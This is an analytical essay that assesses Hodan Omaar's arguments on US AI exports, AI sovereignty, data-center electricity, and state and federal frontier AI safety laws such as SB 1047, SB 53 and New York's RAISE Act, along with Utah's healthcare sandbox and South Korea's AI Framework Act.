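In 2025, Omaar turned to the competition for other countries' business. The Trump administration planned to export packages of American chips, models and software to friendly governments. In *The Hard Part Won’t Be Exporting US AI*, Omaar (2025) argued that a package alone would not keep those governments as partners.

Her main reason was that a Chinese state bank can lend a foreign government the money for an entire project. The government then hires Chinese companies, which take little risk. American agencies mostly offer guarantees, insurance or part of the financing, so American companies still carry most of the risk. Because Washington cannot change that everywhere, Omaar wanted it to choose countries with good digital foundations but too little capital and computing power, such as Kenya and Nigeria.

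She also wanted projects that met local needs. At Konza Technopolis, a planned technology city in Kenya, China provided loans and paid to train local workers, while Huawei built a data center and traffic systems. She advised against promoting American AI by appealing to democratic values, because cuts to foreign aid and changes in foreign policy had used up the goodwill that appeal depended on.

Many governments feared that Washington might cut off their access, so Omaar called for binding guarantees. Their fear proved justified on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, according to consensusdrift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer that day.

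#### AI sovereignty

That order is also a test of Omaar's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* (2025). She says "AI sovereignty" can mean either that a country tries to build its own AI and avoid foreign suppliers, or that it uses foreign AI but sets the terms on which it operates. She opposes both as protectionism.

Her example of the second kind is Britain, which welcomes American companies but favours computing facilities on British soil for important public projects. Omaar argues that a server's location does not make it secure or change a company's duties under privacy law. If an American service is equally safe, she sees no good reason to prefer a local one.

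The June order supports her argument about location, because a customer using Anthropic's models in a British data center would have lost them too. But it weakens her case against the first kind of sovereignty, because a country with its own capable model would have kept working. Building one may still be a poor choice if it is expensive and far behind the best models, but it is reasonable to want a fallback, and Omaar accepts the worry behind it by calling for guarantees.

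She partly blamed Washington, arguing that tariffs and talk of a choice between America and China encouraged allies to protect themselves. Chavez (2026) described a similar mismatch the following February in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*. The United States was offering sovereignty on its own terms, while many countries were trying to depend on it less.

In December 2025, Omaar took these ideas to the Commerce Department. In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, Omaar (2025) asked the department to help companies export rather than act as a gatekeeper. She wanted it to favour priority regions, include allies as partners and offer an open, competitive alternative to sovereignty. The following month she made a similar case for allies before a summit in India, according to ITIF's *Publications*.

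The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports Program* (2026) reported 78 applications from groups of firms. This shows that many firms want to sell, but Omaar's harder question, whether foreign governments will still be buying in ten years, remains open.

In an April 2026 article, she applied the same thinking to an ally's rules, Japan's draft code on AI and intellectual property. She warned that the code's disclosure requirements could deter investment and pull Japan away from American policy. She preferred transparency standards in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, an international effort that Japan had launched through the G7.

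### Electricity for data centers

China has a clear advantage in electricity. Wang reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States. American data centers have to connect to a grid with less spare capacity, and households worry about their electricity bills.

Omaar wanted to reward flexible demand, which could ease this. Suppose a grid can supply 100 units of power and demand reaches 95 on a few hot evenings. A new data center that always draws 10 units would overload the grid on those evenings, so the utility would have to build more capacity. If the center can cut its use to 5 units at those times, the existing grid can just meet demand. For the rest of the year, the center pays for power that the grid could already produce.

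In April 2026, two months after opposing the GRID Act, Omaar argued that with the right rules, data centers could steady prices, strengthen the grid and supply useful heat.

How far this works depends on what the computers are doing. A company can pause training a model for an hour, but customers who ask a chatbot a question expect an immediate answer. Flexible centers still need power lines, and electricity for the rest of the day, so lawmakers would have to decide how much of that cost households should bear.

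## State AI safety laws and the case for a federal one, 2024 to 2026

From February 2024, Omaar also wrote about state AI safety laws. She criticised two California bills and one from New York for broadly the same reason. She argued that Congress should write the rules and that federal law should override state laws, which is known as preemption.

All three measures concern highly capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly relied on a compute threshold, a cut-off based on how much calculation a developer uses to train a model. California and New York both chose 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step such as adding two numbers.

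### SB 1047 and certificates before training

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. He wanted AI developers to guard against catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Before training a model, a developer would have to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have such a capability or come close to it, even after other people had modified the model. A developer that could exclude this would certify so to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Any other developer would have to meet nine requirements.

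Omaar criticized both routes in ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. She argued that developers cannot know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and quoted a leading paper on frontier regulation to show that researchers are unsure even about existing systems. This was her best point, because the bill set a demanding standard. But she did not mention that the original text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also let a company train a model under the nine requirements, test it and then certify it.

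Developers would have signed the early certificate under penalty of perjury. Omaar warned that they might face a felony charge if someone later used their model in a harmful way they had not foreseen. That seems unlikely, because perjury in California means wilfully declaring something true while knowing it is false, so an honest mistake would not count. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains this definition in a reply to the bill's critics in general.

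Financial penalties were a more realistic danger than the felony. A developer that had overlooked foreseeable risks could not rely on its certificate, and the Attorney General could sue for up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour. For a $100 million model, the penalty could therefore reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Omaar did not mention these penalties, though they would have supported her argument better than the felony did.

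Omaar summarized one of the nine requirements as the ability to shut a model down promptly, "including all copies and derivatives". The bill's text covered only machines in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Because it did not say which person, she had reason to worry that developers would have to shut down every copy of a model that anyone can download, which none could do. A later version, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controls.

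Another requirement was to "implement all covered guidance", which included applicable guidance from NIST and the new state agency, standards from other bodies, and practices that industry or outside experts generally recognised. Omaar rightly called this a tall order. Experts disagree, and nobody keeps a complete list of best practices, so a company could not be sure when it had complied. Some of the other requirements were much easier than her phrase "formidable nine-step regulatory regime" suggests, such as sending the agency a copy of the company's safety plan and reviewing the plan once a year.

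Wiener then changed much of the bill. Calvin lists the main changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, required "reasonable care" instead of a stricter assurance, and moved the duty to record specific tests from before training to before release. The requirement to implement all covered guidance was also gone. These changes met most of Omaar's specific objections, although the bill kept a compute threshold and now required yearly independent audits from 2026.

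Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, which is close to what Omaar later wrote about compute thresholds. But he disagreed with her main conclusion, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Senator Wiener replied in a statement from his office that developers now faced no binding restrictions, and he blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis" over technology.

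### What became of the AI Safety Institute

In February 2024, Omaar had thought Wiener was wrong to expect little from Washington. She cited the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up at NIST after an executive order by President Biden. She wrote that California should not duplicate the institute's work.

The institute continued under the new president as CAISI, and later tested Chinese models from Moonshot and DeepSeek. By mid-2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. This is much of what Omaar had hoped for. However, companies take part voluntarily, and the centre has been unstable. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving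 the head of NIST temporarily in charge.

By November the centre still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But it was still doing some work, and later that month it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

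A new administration can easily redirect an office that the previous one created by executive action, so such an office was a weak substitute for a law for anyone worried about catastrophic risk. By October 2025, Omaar was asking for a federal statute, which would be harder to undo.

### SB 53: good rules from the wrong government

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, though they largely decide what to promise in it.

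In *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, Omaar approved of incident reports because they let regulators learn from real failures, and of whistleblower protections because they give employees a safe way to report concerns. She also preferred published frameworks, which rely partly on pressure from customers and the public, to the outside audits in SB 1047. She objected that the revenue threshold penalises companies for their size and that the compute threshold misses smaller but capable models. She suggested replacing the compute threshold with criteria based on capability.

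Her own objection to SB 1047 also applies to that suggestion. Before training a model, a company can estimate how much computation it will use but, as she had argued, cannot reliably predict what the model will be able to do. Capability criteria would work for duties that begin once a model exists, but less well for telling a company in advance whether the law will apply to it.

Her summary of the law is mostly accurate, but the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) differs from it in several places:

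- Developers do not have to notify the state before a release. They publish a report on their own website, before or at the time of release.
- The list of what the report must contain does not include whether the model is open-source or available through an API (a connection for other software), as she wrote.
- The Attorney General cannot simply impose fines. He has to sue, and only developers above the revenue line face the $1 million penalties.
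- The monthly whistleblower updates go to the employee who made the report. They are not updates to the reporting channel.

Together these make the law somewhat lighter than the one she described. The incident reporting she praised is also narrower than it sounds. The theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. An earlier version covered more, but legislators limited several categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Regulators will therefore not hear about some of the near misses they could learn the most from.

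#### Fragmentation

Omaar would have accepted much of this in a federal law, even with its flaws. Her first argument against a state version was that an AI company has to obey the law in every state where it operates, not only the one where it is based. She was responding to supporters who said that California could set a national standard because it hosts 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. She expected other states to "imitate the idea but not clone the details", as they had with privacy laws. Companies would then pay to comply many times over, with money they could have spent on research. She called this fragmentation, and concluded that state action harms innovation "by definition".

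The work a second state's AI safety law adds for a company depends on how much it differs from the first. Suppose a company spends 1,000 hours on its safety framework and 20 hours on each state's filing. Complying in one state would take 1,020 hours, in two 1,040, and in fifty 2,000. If each state also required a different framework, the total would be far higher. Omaar doesn't estimate the actual costs, and the companies that face the heaviest duties have revenue above $500 million.

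#### The effect on Congress

Omaar also argued that SB 53 would delay federal legislation. Its supporters saw it as a stopgap until Congress acted, and the law does not apply where federal law preempts it. But she expected Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz to treat California's rules as the far left of the debate and measure any concession against them, which would make a compromise harder to reach. Because a lasting preemption law needs Democratic votes, and she saw common ground on transparency, she argued that Democrats should give up quick victories in the states and negotiate in Washington.

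She added that catastrophic risks cross state lines. California cannot police someone in Ohio who misuses a model, whereas federal agencies can. This is a good reason to want a federal law, but not to go without state laws in the meantime, since people in Ohio can also read a framework that a company publishes in California.

Her bargaining argument also assumes that Congress would be willing to act if the states held back. There was little evidence of that before SB 53. In the summer of 2025, Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, when no state yet had a frontier safety law in force for Republicans to react against.

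### New York's almost identical law

In December 2025, within three months of Omaar's prediction, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, Omaar accepted that the RAISE Act and SB 53 share compute and revenue thresholds and define catastrophe similarly. She objected that meeting one state's requirements does not satisfy the other's, so the same companies must file twice about the same risks. She named three differences: New York sets a faster deadline for reporting incidents, requires companies to disclose large owners, and charges fees to fund its new oversight office. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists several more.

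| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Disclosure of owners with 5 percent or more | No | Yes |
| Fees for large developers | No | A share of the office's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
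| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No |
| Agency power to add reporting duties | No | Yes |

The whistleblower row conflicts with Omaar's account, which lists such protections among the features the laws share. She also explained that the thresholds are the same, but ended by accusing New York of setting different ones. The inconsistency over thresholds probably arose because, according to an editor's note, she first analysed an earlier version of the bill, which used a different threshold, and later revised the article.

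Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same two laws in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They pointed out that New York copied much of California's text word for word, and that developers were not yet facing the large extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. New York can also accept a federal standard as equivalent to its own, so a company that met it would not have to comply twice. That will help only once such a standard exists, and it does not remove the need to file in two states.

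They have the stronger argument on the deadlines. Reporting to both states is a nuisance, but hardly what Omaar called "death by a thousand cuts". A company that discovers an incident on a Monday morning can send the same report to both states by Thursday, and California lets it file an amended version later. Doing so leaves the company twelve fewer days to prepare the California report and one more form to submit.

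New York's power to add reporting duties, which Omaar did not mention, is more of a threat to uniformity. The state's Department of Financial Services can write new rules without waiting for the legislature, so two similar laws could diverge. The same power weakens another of her objections, that states freeze their provisional judgments into law, because an agency that can rewrite its rules is less likely to be stuck with old ones. California's record weakens that objection too, since its legislature moved in nineteen months from SB 1047 to a bill she liked much better.

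She also argued that either California's reporting deadline is inadequate or New York's shorter one is unnecessary. But legislators often cannot know which deadline works until states have tried both, which is why CSIS treats the states as test beds. For example, none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

### Did other states copy the details?

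Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Omaar predicted that those states would adopt the idea but change the details. She was only partly right about New York, which also copied many of the details.

Illinois is a better example for her. Its law, SB 315, follows the same general pattern but requires outside evaluation, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used it. Large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislators considered audits for SB 53 but took them out. An audit costs far more than an extra form because a company has to hire the auditor, open its records and answer the findings.

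Even so, a developer can obey all three laws at once, because no state forbids what another requires. It can report within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers and pay for an audit. In practice, the strictest state on each point may set the rule for the whole country. Omaar's articles concentrate on conflicting rules, though she could fairly make a different objection, that Illinois has too much influence because voters elsewhere never chose its audits. Nobody has yet had to comply with more than one of these laws, because those in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

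### The federal bills in December 2026

The Trump administration wanted preemption too. In a December 2025 executive order, it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that a leaked draft had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not. They thought only Congress was likely to be able to override the RAISE Act. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would do so, according to CSIS.

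Congress has not passed a federal AI safety law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI news publication Transformer on 4 December 2026, described three major proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.

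None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a company could face both a federal regulator and Illinois's auditors, which would be close to the worst outcome in Omaar's view.

The proposals also count against part of her bargaining argument. SB 53 did not remain the leftmost position in the debate, because the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would both go much further. But the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer, which fits her view that a bipartisan deal would be hard to reach. It is hard to tell how much California influenced these developments, because the April 2026 release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, had made even the White House more concerned about safety.

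### Utah's supervised trials

Omaar does not oppose every state AI policy. *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Omaar, 2026) recommended the state's regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under supervision with some rules relaxed.

Her example was Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. A patient scans a code at the pharmacy and answers questions. The system checks the patient's identity and medication history, then authorises the refill within minutes if the request meets the state's criteria for one of about 190 low-risk drugs. Normally a doctor would have to approve the refill, and patients sometimes miss doses while they wait. Utah has agreed not to take action against pharmacists and doctors who rely on the system within the pilot's limits. In return, Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions.

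Omaar saw four advantages in the trial. Useful tools reach patients instead of falling under a general ban, and regulators learn where the real risks are before they write rules. Everyone knows in advance who is responsible if something goes wrong. The trial may also expose steps in the ordinary process that cause delay without protecting anyone. She reported no results, so she made a case for running the trial but could not show that it worked.

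A sandbox in one state also creates a local exception, since Doctronic cannot use its Utah agreement in Nevada. Omaar did not discuss this. She could reply that states already license doctors and pharmacists, and that Utah was removing an obstacle, whereas California had added a duty. Both distinctions are reasonable, but they suggest that she cares about what the rules require as well as whether they are state or federal.

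### South Korea's single law

South Korea's AI Framework Act has the national scope that Omaar wanted for a law in the United States. South Korea's National Assembly passed the act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), which she wrote with Sejin Kim, praised the act's unified approach because a presidential committee could set a single direction and allocate money according to the plan.

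Kim and Omaar thought the regulation was much worse. The definition of an AI system was so broad that it might cover statistical models in a spreadsheet. The committee could press ministries to change their rules, although a health ministry knows more about medical AI than a central body does. They wanted to keep the central plan and leave regulation to the ministries. They also wanted measurable results instead of paperwork, and voluntary provenance standards instead of compulsory labels on AI content.

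Their alternative to the law's compute threshold was for South Korea's AI safety institute to test models after release, watch for failures and publish what it found. This would judge models by what they do, which is an improvement for faults that show up gradually. It is less suited to the dangers SB 1047 was meant to address, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because a test after release may come too late. A compute threshold is a crude measure of danger, but regulators can at least use it to decide which models to examine first.

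The government kept the threshold in its enforcement decree, which applies safety duties to systems at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. How much this will burden companies is open to dispute. Min, in *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, wrote that the draft decree prioritized industrial promotion so heavily that the regulation was largely symbolic. If Min is right, Kim and Omaar overestimated the burden of the rules, and the rules protect South Koreans less than the text of the law suggests.
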